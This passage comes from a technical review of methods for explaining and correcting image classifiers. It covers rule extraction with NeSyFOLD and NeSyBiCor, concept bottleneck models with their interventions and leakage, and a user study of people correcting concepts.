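It adds the scores over the ten images and rescales them. It then names the filter after the highest-scoring concept and any others within a chosen margin of it. With scores of 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, and a margin of 0.1, the name is "cabinets1_door1". The numbers in the name distinguish filters that share a concept.

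Padalkar and colleagues call this score intersection over union, but their printed formula, unlike Network Dissection's, does not divide by the union. This favours concepts that cover a large area. Suppose a filter responds to a region of 100 pixels, 40 showing a mirror and 60 showing the wall around it, in a picture with 1,000 pixels of wall in total and no other mirror. The printed formula gives 0.6 for "wall" and 0.4 for "mirror", while true intersection over union gives 0.06 and 0.4. If the program follows the printed formula, some filters named after walls, floors or sky may respond to smaller things in front of them, and a person is likely to forbid background concepts like these.

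The researchers checked the names by hand on test images. They counted a name as correct for an image if at least one of its concepts was visible in the region where the filter responded. Names with more concepts passed more often, as expected from such a lenient test, but a name with four concepts is less useful to someone deciding what to forbid.

### Do the rules describe the network?

Fidelity is the share of test images for which the rules and the original network predict the same class. It matters here because a person reads the rules in order to find out what is wrong with the network. Padalkar and colleagues measured it on subsets of Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, and on German traffic signs, using a standard network called VGG16. The last column counts every mention of a filter in the rules:

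| Classes | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Size of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 97% | 92% | 0.93 | 28 |
| The same and kitchen | 94% | 84% | 0.85 | 49 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96% | 92% | 0.94 | 26 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89% | 79% | 0.83 | 60 |
| Five kinds of room | 85% | 64% | 0.67 | 131 |
| Ten kinds of room | 70% | 42% | 0.46 | 131 |
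| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 0.75 | 418 |

With two or three classes, the rules approximate the network fairly well. With ten kinds of room, their output differs from the network's on more than half the images, so a fault in the rules may not exist in the network. NeSyFOLD still improved on its predecessor, *ERIC* (2020), by Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, which extracts rules with a method similar to a decision tree. Longer rules made ERIC more faithful but also made the program larger. On the five datasets with fidelity figures for both systems, NeSyFOLD's rules averaged 0.73 and ERIC's 0.70. The difference in size was greater, with NeSyFOLD's rules averaging a size of 120 and ERIC's 211 over all seven datasets.

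Fidelity measures only how closely the rules' predictions match the network's, so rules with high fidelity may still rely on different features. This matters especially for confounders. If every desert road in the collection has both open sky and sandy ground, a rule about sky will agree with a network that relies on sand.

### The desert road and the sky

NeSyBiCor's running example is a network that distinguishes desert roads from streets. One of the extracted rules classified a picture as a desert road if a sky filter was active. Open sky often appears with desert roads but doesn't define them.

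For each class, the person lists undesired concepts, which should not count in the class's favour, and desired concepts, which should. For desert roads, the researchers listed sky and building as undesired, and ground, sand and desert as desired. The lists can include concepts that no rule uses yet, in case the network starts using them during retraining.

The program then converts a word like "sky" into a vector it can use in a loss. The rules for desert roads contained two sky filters, which might respond to clear blue sky and evening sky. For each filter, the program takes the ten training images that activate it most, writes the filter's map for each image as a vector, and averages the ten vectors. The concept vector for sky is the mean of these two averages. A concept that appears in no rule gets no vector.

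Retraining adds the following term to cross-entropy:

$$L_{SS} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left[\lambda_B\sum_{b\in B}\cos(r_j^i, r_b) \;-\; \lambda_G\sum_{g\in G}\cos(r_j^i, r_g)\right]$$

The set $B$ contains the undesired concepts and $G$ the desired ones, with concept vectors $r_b$ and $r_g$. The vector $r_j^i$ is the map of filter $j$ for image $i$. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The loss therefore rises when any filter's output resembles an undesired concept and falls when it resembles a desired one. Padalkar and colleagues set $\lambda_B$ to 0.05 and $\lambda_G$ to 0.001, so similarity to undesired concepts is weighted 50 times as heavily as similarity to desired ones.

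Filters can respond to the push by learning another version of the same thing, such as dense cloud instead of clear sky. Every five epochs (passes through the training images), the program therefore extracts the rules again, calculates new concept vectors and averages them with the old ones. ProtoPDebug's repeated rounds address the same problem, as new confounders surfaced there after a correction. But ProtoPDebug keeps every rejected cut-out, whereas NeSyBiCor halves the weight of the older vectors with each update. After five updates, the original clear sky contributes only about 3% of the vector, so a filter could drift back to it.

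### What the concept vectors contain

A single filter's map has one number per position, so a vector made from it records where the filter responded. The mean for a sky filter is high at positions near the top of the picture and low elsewhere. The cosine measures whether another filter responds in the same places, regardless of what it responds to.

In an invented example with four positions (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right), the concept vector for sky is (2, 2, 0, 0). A sky filter with the output (2, 2, 0, 0) has a cosine of 1 with this vector. A treetop filter with the output (3, 1, 0, 0) has a cosine of 0.89, so the loss penalises it almost as heavily. A sand filter with the output (0, 0, 2, 1) has a cosine of 0.

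This works well for sky and sand, which occupy different parts of most photographs. It resembles pixel-level feedback with one average mask for all images, so it should have the same difficulty with concepts that share a location. For example, the method could not separate a cube's colour from its shape, because filters for the two would respond at the same positions. Padalkar and colleagues interpret the vectors as representations of the patterns themselves and do not discuss this limitation.

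### Six small sets of scenes

The researchers tested NeSyBiCor on six subsets of Places with two or three classes each, using 4,000 training and 1,000 test images per class. They chose the undesired and desired concepts themselves and retrained each network for 50 epochs. In the table, accuracy is that of the extracted rules, and the undesired share is the proportion of classified training images whose decision involved an undesired concept:

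| Classes | Accuracy | Undesired share | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 0.86 → 0.78 | 66% → 47% | 0.87 → 0.74 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 0.91 → 0.93 | 36% → 1% | 0.93 → 0.86 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 0.79 → 0.74 | 67% → 29% | 0.82 → 0.78 |
| Bathroom, bedroom | 0.92 → 0.93 | 11% → 0% | 0.92 → 0.88 |
| Desert road, street | 0.97 → 0.97 | 46% → 0% | 0.97 → 0.96 |
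| Desert road, highway | 0.86 → 0.86 | 46% → 36% | 0.91 → 0.77 |
| Mean | 0.89 → 0.87 | 45% → 19% | 0.90 → 0.83 |

In the running example, the corrected rules for desert roads and streets no longer used sky, and accuracy did not change. The only filter that counted in favour of a desert road was named "ground1_road1".

The rules also became much shorter. The average number of different filters they used fell from 18.5 to 6.5, which makes them easier to check. The researchers did not retrain a network for another 50 epochs without the new loss for comparison, so the rules may have become shorter partly because of the extra training.

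The correction worked least well on the three room classes. Accuracy fell by 8 points, and almost half the decisions still involved a wall, a floor or a kitchen cabinet. These concepts cover much of any indoor photograph and often touch the desired ones. A sink is usually set into a cabinet, for example, and a bed stands on the floor. A loss that compares locations would have trouble separating them. The researchers suggest that more classes make it harder for filters to find alternatives. However, the correction was almost complete for desert roads, forest roads and streets, which are also three classes.

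For desert roads and highways, the share of decisions that used an undesired concept fell by only 10 percentage points. The share that used a desired concept and no undesired one also fell, from 47% to 29%. Forbidding sky had partly moved the network to concepts that were on neither list, which the rules relied on in the remaining third of decisions.

### Did the network itself improve?

All these figures describe the rules, so they apply directly only when the rules classify the images and the network just supplies the filters. They may not hold for someone who keeps the network's own final layers. After correction, the rules for the three rooms disagreed with the network on 26% of the test images, up from 13%. The paper doesn't report the retrained networks' own accuracy.

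A more serious gap is that no test used images in which the unwanted concepts stop helping. CLEVR-Hans had test pictures with the cube in other colours, and the sugar beet study at least replaced the agar. Here the test and training photographs come from the same collection, so sky presumably still appears with desert roads. Padalkar and colleagues point out that lower accuracy on these images could mean higher accuracy on images from another source. That is possible, but the 8 points lost on rooms could equally mean that retraining simply damaged the network. Photographs of streets under a wide sky, or of desert roads shot from above, would have helped to settle this.

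The filter names add another uncertainty, because the undesired share depends entirely on them and a filter can respond to several concepts. If a corrected filter called "ground1_road1" also responds to a strip of sky at the horizon, it still counts as clean. ADE20k's vocabulary also limits the names. The researchers would have preferred "sand1_road1" for this filter, but the available masks did not support it.

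### One concept, two classes

The lists for different classes can contradict each other. "Tree" is desired for forest roads and undesired for streets, while "building" is desired for streets and undesired for both kinds of road. All three classes occur together in one of the six subsets.

The loss cannot express this because its formula has one set of undesired concepts and one set of desired ones, and applies both to every filter on every image, regardless of class. If "tree" has a vector in each set, the larger $\lambda_B$ should push the filters away from trees even on pictures of forests.

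Yet the correction worked very well on this subset, cutting the undesired share from 36% to 1% and slightly raising accuracy. Most likely, the conflict never arose. The program computes a vector only for concepts that already count in favour of a class, so if no rule recognised streets by their trees, it would have computed no tree vector for streets. In that case, whether a contradiction does harm would depend on which rules the network has learned.

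The underlying difficulty is that classes share filters. A user who wants trees to count for forest roads but not for streets needs the later layers to use the tree filter differently, not a change to the filter itself. She could specify this with the class-specific masks of Stammer and colleagues. NeSyBiCor's loss acts only on the filters, so the layers after them are adjusted only through the cross-entropy loss.

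Forbidding a concept that a class needs is also risky. In the journal version of the paper, Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2025) warn that if a user forbade "bed", the network might have no other way to recognise a bedroom. The method has no step that would warn the user beforehand.

### More accurate rules

Later work by the same group has focused on extracting better rules. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) attribute the lost accuracy to thresholding the values of filters that were not trained to be either on or off. They therefore assign a few filters to each class before training. An additional loss pushes the values of a class's filters towards 1 on pictures of that class and those of the other filters towards 0.

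Choosing the filters at random worked best. Averaged over the seven datasets in the earlier table, the rules reached 87% accuracy, compared with 78% for the best earlier version of NeSyFOLD, and were about half as long. They came within 3 percentage points of the network's accuracy. Fidelity rose from 0.80 to 0.87 on average, though it was only 0.63 for ten kinds of room.

Vision transformers have replaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision, but they are harder to interpret. They divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. This exchange spreads information across the network and makes single concepts difficult to isolate, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). In *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) replace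 the last layer with 128 new units and train them with three losses. The first makes the units' outputs similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes, the second pushes each output towards 0 or 1, and the third keeps most outputs at 0. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules from the units.

Their system, NeSyViT, averaged 98% accuracy on the same seven datasets, 5 points more than an unmodified transformer. On ten kinds of room it scored 94%, compared with 76%. The rules are also very short. For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens there are only three:

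1. If the "bed" unit is active, the picture shows a bedroom.
2. Otherwise, if a unit named after a water cooler, a tray, a refrigerator and a range is inactive, it shows a bathroom.
3. Otherwise, if the "refrigerator" unit is active, it shows a kitchen.

These rules are 99% accurate, but no bathroom fixture appears in them. Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that the names are less reliable than they are for convolutional networks, and that two of the three units respond to a mixture of things.

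Both methods train their filters or units on class labels, so the filters or units may represent classes more than concepts. NeSyViT needed 43 rules and about 44 units for 43 traffic signs, roughly one unit per class. A unit that is on for nearly every bedroom and off for nearly everything else is a bedroom detector, even if it is named "bed" based on the masks. It could be detecting the bed together with a confounder, such as a certain kind of wallpaper, and the rule would look the same.

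That would make the rules less useful for correction, although they are more accurate. In the older rules for desert roads, sky had its own filters, so a person could object to those without objecting to the whole class. Neither of the newer papers tests whether a person can correct a network through its rules. In the wider field, Rader and Russo found that most systems combining neural networks with answer set programming had been tested on simple inputs, relied on hand-written knowledge and scaled poorly.

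## Overwriting concepts at prediction time: concept bottleneck models

NeSyBiCor and ProtoPDebug have to retrain the network before a person's corrections take effect. With a concept bottleneck model, a radiologist who disagrees with the prediction for an X-ray can change the concept values for that X-ray and get a new prediction immediately.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived a design that researchers had used around 2009 to recognise faces and animals. Ordinary neural networks had since outperformed it, which created the impression that models using readable concepts had to be less accurate.

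### Two stages and three ways to train them

A concept bottleneck model has the two-level design described earlier. The first stage $g$ computes the concept values $\hat c = g(x)$ from a picture $x$, and the second stage $f$ computes the prediction $\hat y = f(\hat c)$ from those values alone. To build one, a developer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer to one unit per concept, and adds a loss that trains each unit to match a human label for its concept. Every training picture therefore needs concept labels as well as a class label, but new pictures need neither.

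Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two stages:

- Independent training fits them separately. The second stage learns from the true concept labels and receives the first stage's predictions only once the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits the first stage, then trains the second on its predictions, so the second stage can adapt to the first stage's typical mistakes.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising

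$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

Here $L_Y$ measures the error in the final prediction, $L_{C_j}$ measures the error in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept labels. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network with one narrow layer. As $\lambda$ grows very large, the result approaches that of sequential training.

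### Knees and birds

The first test used 36,369 knee X-rays. The model had to predict the severity of osteoarthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the space in the joint. The second test used the CUB200 bird photographs with 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. For the knees, the error is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and the true grade:

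| Model | Knees, RMSE | Birds, share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Predicting through concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the X-rays matched an ordinary network trained on all of them. Radiologists use these same ten concepts to assign the grade, so the list probably contains nearly everything the grade depends on. On the bird images, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

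The models predicted the bird attributes with an error of about 3%. When Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find the same attributes inside an ordinary network, the error was 9%. Developers who know in advance which concepts experts will want to discuss do better to train a model to predict them than to look for them in a network afterwards.

### One correction, worked by hand

Suppose the second stage for the knees is a simple weighted sum with invented weights:

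$$\hat y = 0.1 + 1.2\,c_{\text{spur}} + 1.4\,c_{\text{narrowing}} + 0.3\,c_{\text{calcification}}$$

For one X-ray, the first stage outputs 0.9 for a bone spur, 0.2 for narrowing and 0.1 for calcification. The predicted grade is 0.1 + 1.08 + 0.28 + 0.03 = 1.49. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an imaging artefact and replaces 0.9 with 0. The grade drops by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, to 0.41.

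This intervention corrects only one prediction. The weight on spurs is still 1.2, and the first stage will still label the same artefact as a spur in the next patient's X-ray.

She can also change a value to test the model, for example to see whether it would still predict severe arthritis without the spur. The result shows how the model behaves, not what would happen to the patient if the spur were removed. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help to predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong value for swelling can then improve the prediction, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

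Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing the model's concept values with the true ones from the dataset, always in the same order. Replacing two of the ten values reduced the error in grading the knees from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the true values came from a single radiologist, while the grade was the consensus of several. The researchers take this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but they add that only careful human studies could establish it.

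The training method affected how well interventions worked. The independent model was slightly worse than the others without interventions but the best once all ten values had been replaced, because its second stage had learned from true values. Interventions also helped less when the researchers replaced the second stage, a small three-layer network, with a weighted sum like the one above. They could not explain why.

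The birds required more intervention. Many attributes describe the same property, such as a red wing and a black wing, so the simulated expert supplied the values for a whole group at once. It still took several groups to produce a large gain, partly because the program selected them in random order.

The feedback was also idealized. The attribute labels were noisy, so the researchers gave every bird the values that most birds of its species had. If most crows in the dataset have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. The simulated expert therefore supplied what is typical of the correct species, whereas a person looking at an unusual crow would enter what she sees. The researchers replaced only the values of visible parts, but they still describe the results as optimistic.

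### When a true value makes the prediction worse

One of the knee models became slightly less accurate when the researchers gave it true concept values. It was a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$, so training had put far more weight on the grade than on the concept labels.

The likely cause is leakage, which occurs when concept values carry information about the class beyond what the concepts mean. A hypothetical model whose only concept is the presence of a spur shows how this can happen. It outputs 0.4 for knees without a spur, which all have grade 0. For knees with a spur, it outputs 0.6 if the grade is 1 and 0.8 if the grade is 2. If any value above 0.5 counts as a spur, the concept detector is never wrong. The second stage calculates $5c - 2$, where $c$ is the concept value, and this always gives the right grade.

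A radiologist looks at a grade 1 knee, sees the spur, and changes the model's value from 0.6 to 1. The formula now gives 5 − 2 = 3, the most severe grade. Her correction was accurate, but it changed a correct prediction into one that is two grades too high. The model's values between 0.5 and 1 also encoded the grade, and she unknowingly overwrote that information.

Leakage can also make a correction useless. If a model spreads information about the grade across all ten values, replacing one may barely change the prediction.

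A test of concept accuracy would not reveal the problem in this example. Results in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) support this. They trained four versions of the model on the bird photographs, and all four predicted the concepts with 95.6% accuracy but differed in how well they classified the birds. The jointly trained version with graded concept values classified 70.8% of the birds correctly, and the one with values forced to yes or no classified 65.0% correctly. The two independently trained versions, one with each kind of value, both reached about 64%.

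Graded values thus helped only when the second stage could learn from them. Some of the extra accuracy may be legitimate, since a value of 0.6 can reflect real doubt about a blurred wing, but some may come from leakage, and accuracy alone cannot separate the two. According to Galliamov and colleagues, earlier work had found leakage with both graded and yes-or-no values, and that independent training came closest to preserving the concepts' intended meaning.

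Their own remedy is an additional training term. Mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. With $X$ for the picture, $Z$ for the network's internal representation, $C$ for the concept values and $Y$ for the class, training maximises

$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;C)$$

The last term discourages concept values from carrying more detail about the picture than necessary. The paper reports substantially less leakage and more effective interventions. Class accuracy on the birds rose from 70.8% to 72.7% for the joint model with graded values, but it fell slightly for several models on a collection of animal photographs.

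The formula may not fit the knee example well, because the hidden record of the grade is information about the class, and the second term rewards keeping it. The penalty should work better against image details unrelated to the class.

When their list of concepts is incomplete, developers sometimes add a direct connection from the picture to the class, which causes a related problem. Koh and colleagues warn that a person can then no longer change a concept cleanly, because the connection may carry information about the same concept. For example, a radiologist could delete the spur from the list while the model continued to use it.

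### Storing corrections for similar pictures

Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023) objected in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* that the usual procedure discards each correction after one use. They added a memory to an independently trained concept bottleneck model. When a person corrects the concept values for a picture, the program stores the corrected values with the picture's encoding $x_e$, the list of numbers that enters the last layer of the first stage.

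The program finds the stored encoding closest to a new picture's encoding. If the distance $\|x_e - x'_e\|$ is no greater than a threshold $t_d$, it copies the stored correction to the new picture. Otherwise the model predicts as usual. With a low threshold, the program rarely reuses corrections, but with a high one it applies them to pictures where they are false. The researchers choose the highest threshold at which reuse does not reduce accuracy.

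They tested the memory on three tasks with simulated corrections. The first used bird photographs altered by noise, blur or changed colours. In the other two, the concept was which digit a picture shows and the class was whether that digit is odd or even. One digit task had 95% of the nines missing from training, and the other used ColorMNIST, with its misleading colours. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on the data behind the corrections. The table gives class accuracy:

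| Test | No reuse | Memory | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered bird photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits with few nines | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Digits with misleading colours | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

The memory mostly applied corrections to images the model would otherwise have misclassified. On the bird photographs it matched to a stored correction, accuracy rose from 5% to 89%. But the gains over the whole test sets suggest that it matched only about 4 to 10% of the images.

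The bird test was also an easy test of a memory, because the researchers stored corrections to the original test photographs and then tested the memory on altered copies of them. The result shows that a correction can still work when the lighting changes, but not that it carries over from one albatross to another. The digit tasks are better evidence because their corrections came from different pictures than the ones used for testing. Even a quarter of the stored corrections improved accuracy on both digit tasks, probably because the mistakes followed a pattern.

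Fine-tuning gained 19.5 points against the misleading colours, and the memory gained 6.3. Both needed some pictures without the confounder. Steinmann and colleagues argue that a memory has other advantages, such as needing no training to add a correction. Users can also look through the stored entries and delete any that turn out to be wrong, whereas a single correction is hard to remove from a fine-tuned network.

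Copying corrections can also introduce errors. Suppose the radiologist's correction "no spur" is in the memory and the next X-ray looks very similar but shows a real spur. If its encoding is close enough to the stored one, the program will wrongly apply "no spur" to the new X-ray, and she would have to notice the error and fix it.

The memory can also help decide which pictures to show a person, because the model is likely to be wrong about pictures close to its known mistakes. When the simulated expert corrected the bird photographs flagged this way, the model achieved 75.5% of the maximum possible improvement. Choosing the photographs with the least confident predictions achieved 70.1%, and choosing at random achieved 34.3%.

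The memory's advantage over confidence was larger when the researchers planted a coloured patch in the training photographs of each species. The probability that a randomly chosen mistake ranked above a randomly chosen correct prediction was 85% for the memory and 77% for confidence. A network that relies on a confounder can be confident when it is wrong, so its confidence is a poor way to detect mistakes.

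In a further test, correcting ten of the 28 groups of bird attributes gave about 60% of the achievable improvement. Correcting more than 19 groups added little.

### Changing how much a concept counts

The memory addresses errors in the first stage. If the concept values are right but the class is wrong, the error is in the second stage or in the list of concepts. If the second stage is a weighted sum, a person can change its weights directly. For example, if the radiologist decides that calcification should not affect the grade, she can change its weight from 0.3 to 0, and the change applies to every later patient.

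Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe such an edit in a model built on CLIP, a large pretrained model that relates pictures to text. Their model has no fixed weights from concepts to classes. It gives the picture a value for each concept and does the same for the name of each class. Leaving aside the scaling, the score of class $j$ is the sum of the five largest products

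$$I_c \times T_{j,c}$$

where $I_c$ is the picture's value for concept $c$ and $T_{j,c}$ is the class name's value. Negative values count as zero.

In one case, the model wrongly classified a picture as a barbershop. The main evidence was the concept "a sign that says barbershop", but the picture had no such sign. The researchers set the value of this concept for the class "barbershop" to zero, which corrected the prediction.

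The edit worked but did not fix the actual mistake. A product is above zero only if both of its factors are, so the first stage must have detected a sign that was not there. An intervention would set the picture's value $I_c$ to zero without changing the class, but the researchers changed $T_{j,c}$ instead. If they kept that change, a real barbershop sign would no longer count as evidence for a barbershop in any picture.

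A second case did concern the class side, where the model confused barber chairs with barbershops because "a customer" counted more towards barbershops. Shi and colleagues traced the difference to the language model that supplied the training values, which rated "customer" as closer to "barbershop" (0.36) than to "barber chair" (0.31). Giving both classes the same value corrected five predictions in a sample of 100 and caused two new errors. A lasting edit also affects pictures the person making it has not looked at, so she needs to count corrections and new errors before keeping it.

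The same researchers tested interventions on the picture's values on a much larger scale, on the complete ImageNet and CUB200 test sets. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Labels from an automatic object detector took the place of an expert:

| Change to the picture's concept values | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Add a small amount to every concept labelled present | 87.1% | 83.2% |
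| Add four times that amount | 77.3% | 71.7% |
| Replace all values with 0 or 1 | 49.4% | 58.6% |

Complete replacement, which worked very well on the knee data, corrected 46% of the wrong predictions on ImageNet but turned 50% of the right ones wrong. The small addition corrected 41% of the wrong predictions and turned fewer than 3% of the right ones wrong.

Leakage may have contributed to the collapse, but the labels were also poor. For each picture, the researchers had asked the detector only about concepts on the list for the picture's own class and counted all others as absent. People who checked a sample of strongly active concepts outside these lists found that 73% were present in the picture. Replacing every concept value with these labels therefore set many true concepts to zero, and it also discarded the graded values the model had learned to use.

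The gain from the small addition probably overstates what an expert could achieve. If the test labels also came from class-specific lists, they contain information about the correct class. In a separate analysis, the researchers removed every concept that was not on the list for the correct class. That raised accuracy on ImageNet from 81.9% to 86.5%, nearly as much as the small addition did, without any information about what a particular picture shows.

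### Logic gates between concepts and classes

In a weighted sum, each concept contributes the same amount whatever the values of the others, so the sum cannot express that an arctic fox has white fur or brown fur but not both. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) adds a layer of logic gates to the second stage. Each gate combines two concepts, and a weighted sum of the gates' outputs gives the class scores.

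Training by small steps needs smooth functions, so the gates use formulas that also accept values between 0 and 1. "And" becomes $ab$, "or" becomes $a + b - ab$, and "one or the other but not both" becomes $a + b - 2ab$. Each gate starts with 16 possible operations, and training sets a weight for each. The gate outputs the largest weighted result.

In such a model, the effect of correcting one concept can depend on the value of another, so a person can no longer read it from a single weight. Suppose a gate with the third formula receives 0.9 for white fur and 0.2 for brown fur. Its output is 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.36 = 0.74. If a person sees brown fur as well and changes its value to 1, the output falls to 0.9 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.1. If the value for white fur were 0.1 instead, the same correction would raise the output from 0.26 to 0.9.

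With the gates, the model classified 81.1% of the birds correctly, compared with 75.2% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. On CIFAR100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 55.4% to 68.5%. The gain was only about 1 point on a set of animal photographs, and there was no gain on pictures of more than 500 kinds of scene. On generated pictures of geometric solids, where the researchers knew the true rules, the model recovered all of them.

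For real photographs, there are no known rules to compare the learned ones with. Pairing the concepts at random worked as well as learning the pairs, and as a result many gates combine properties that an expert would never consider together. For example, one learned condition for the Grasshopper Sparrow is that either the bird's main colour is grey or its belly is olive, but not both, which an ornithologist would have trouble judging.

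To test interventions, Vemuri and colleagues took misclassified bird images and replaced 4, 8 or 10 randomly chosen concepts with their true values. In their own model they corrected half as many gates, since each gate has two inputs. They report that these corrections fixed a larger share of the wrong predictions in their model than in any other model they compared.

The test corrected gate outputs, not concepts. The bird model has 312 concepts and 250 gates with two inputs each, so an average concept feeds 1.6 gates. Correcting "olive belly" would affect every gate that uses it, so the result could differ. The test also left out birds that the model classified correctly, so it could not detect cases where a correction turns a right prediction into a wrong one.

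The paper's second measure, Concept Correction Gain, is the average rise in the probability of the correct class after the program corrects the most misleading concept or gate. On the birds it was 0.52 with logic gates and 0.21 without them. The average covers only the pictures whose predictions became correct, so it does not show how often corrections succeed. The program also needs to know the correct class to find the most misleading concept, because it compares the weights for that class with those for the predicted one, and a person who already knew the correct class would not need to look for the concept.

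Leakage could be a problem here too. With the researchers' chosen weight of 0.01 for the concept labels, accuracy on the birds was 81.6%. It fell to 47.2% with a weight of 0.1 and to 41.9% with a weight of 1. Perhaps the high accuracy depends on letting concept values differ from their labels, although a larger weight may simply have disrupted training.

The researchers also found that pictures of the same class had more similar concept values with logic gates than without, and they consider this a strength of the model. But birds of one species can differ in posture, visible parts and plumage, so nearly identical values could also mean that the values encode the species.

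### Noisy and shifted pictures

Concept bottleneck models can resist a confounder better than ordinary networks, even before anyone intervenes. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, using one kind of place for each species. In the test pictures, they changed which place went with which species. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint and independent bottleneck models each misclassified 48.2%.

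The researchers attribute this to many species sharing each attribute. Black wings appeared against many backgrounds in training, so no background predicted black wings as well as it predicted a species. This protection depends on species sharing the concepts. If only one species had black wings, its background would predict the attribute and the species equally well.

Even so, nearly half the predictions were wrong. The average concept error was about 7%, or roughly eight wrong attributes out of 112 per picture, twice as high as on the original photographs. Interventions can correct these errors, but a person has more of them to find in each picture.

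Steinmann and colleagues tried to reduce that work with stored corrections. They trained a model to tell odd from even on handwritten digits, then tested it on photographs of house numbers, where its accuracy was 51.0%, about chance. Adding simulated corrections for some house numbers to the memory raised accuracy to 57.3% overall, and from 39.9% to 60.8% on the pictures that matched a stored correction. The model was still wrong on more than four pictures in ten overall, so it needs new training data more than corrections, although the paper describes the gain as a great improvement.

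Newer designs can add another point of failure. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, replace the single second stage with several formulas. A separate part of the network, the selector, uses the picture to choose among them, and the chosen formula then calculates the prediction from the concept values alone. In the simplest version, each formula $m$ is a weighted sum with its own weights:

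$$\hat y = w_m \cdot c + b_m$$

This lets different kinds of picture follow different rules while keeping each rule short enough to read. In another version, users can choose which mathematical operations the formulas may contain.

An intervention changes $c$ but not the selector's choice. If noise in an X-ray leads the selector to the wrong formula, the radiologist can correct all ten concepts and still get the wrong grade. Information can also reach the grade through the selector's choice without going through the concepts. For example, if there were four formulas with all weights zero and constants $b_m$ of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the selector alone would determine the grade, and correcting a concept would have no effect. Because there are only a few formulas, a person can at least read them all and spot one that ignores the concepts.

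## How people perform when they correct concepts

Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist who always supplied the right concept value, and most later tests of interventions did the same. Real people may overlook a wrong value, change a right one or never use the controls. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues observed 705 people, some of whom could correct a concept bottleneck model while they worked.

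### Emails and sparrows

The participants were native English speakers from the UK, recruited on Prolific. In the first study, 363 of them classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 told apart two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. Most people know what a fraudulent email looks like and few know these sparrows, but people are more likely to disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone" than about whether a bird has a striped chest.

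Each person classified ten items and never found out which answers were right. The model had classified eight of the ten correctly, so anyone who copied it would have scored 80%. The researchers assigned each person to one of four levels of support. One group worked alone, and a second saw the model's label. A third group also saw six concepts as boxes, blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if not. The fourth could also click a box to switch its value, and the model then updated its label. In every group, the person made the final decision.

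| Support | Emails | Birds | Birds the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% | 89% |

All three kinds of support significantly improved accuracy on the emails. On the birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone. But the people who could change concepts did not significantly outperform those who saw only a label in either study. They scored 3 points more than they would have by copying the model.

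The model's mistakes appear to have misled people. The figures for the birds imply that people working alone were right about roughly 70% of the pictures the model got wrong, while those with support were right about 50 to 60%, though these differences were not statistically significant. On the emails, showing the concepts helped people avoid repeating the model's mistakes. People who saw them were right about 68% of the emails the model got wrong, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

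The researchers excluded 38% of the original participants in the bird study for failing attention checks. Most of those who failed were working alone, so the people who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make support look less useful than it was. To keep the groups large enough, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400 participants, but they report that the first 400 alone gave the same results.

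### Which values people changed

People noticed some of the model's errors. On the birds, they changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. On the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones. The odds of changing a right value were 0.06 times the odds of changing a wrong one on the birds, and 0.19 times on the emails. These ratios are lower than those calculated directly from the percentages because they come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people, items and concepts.

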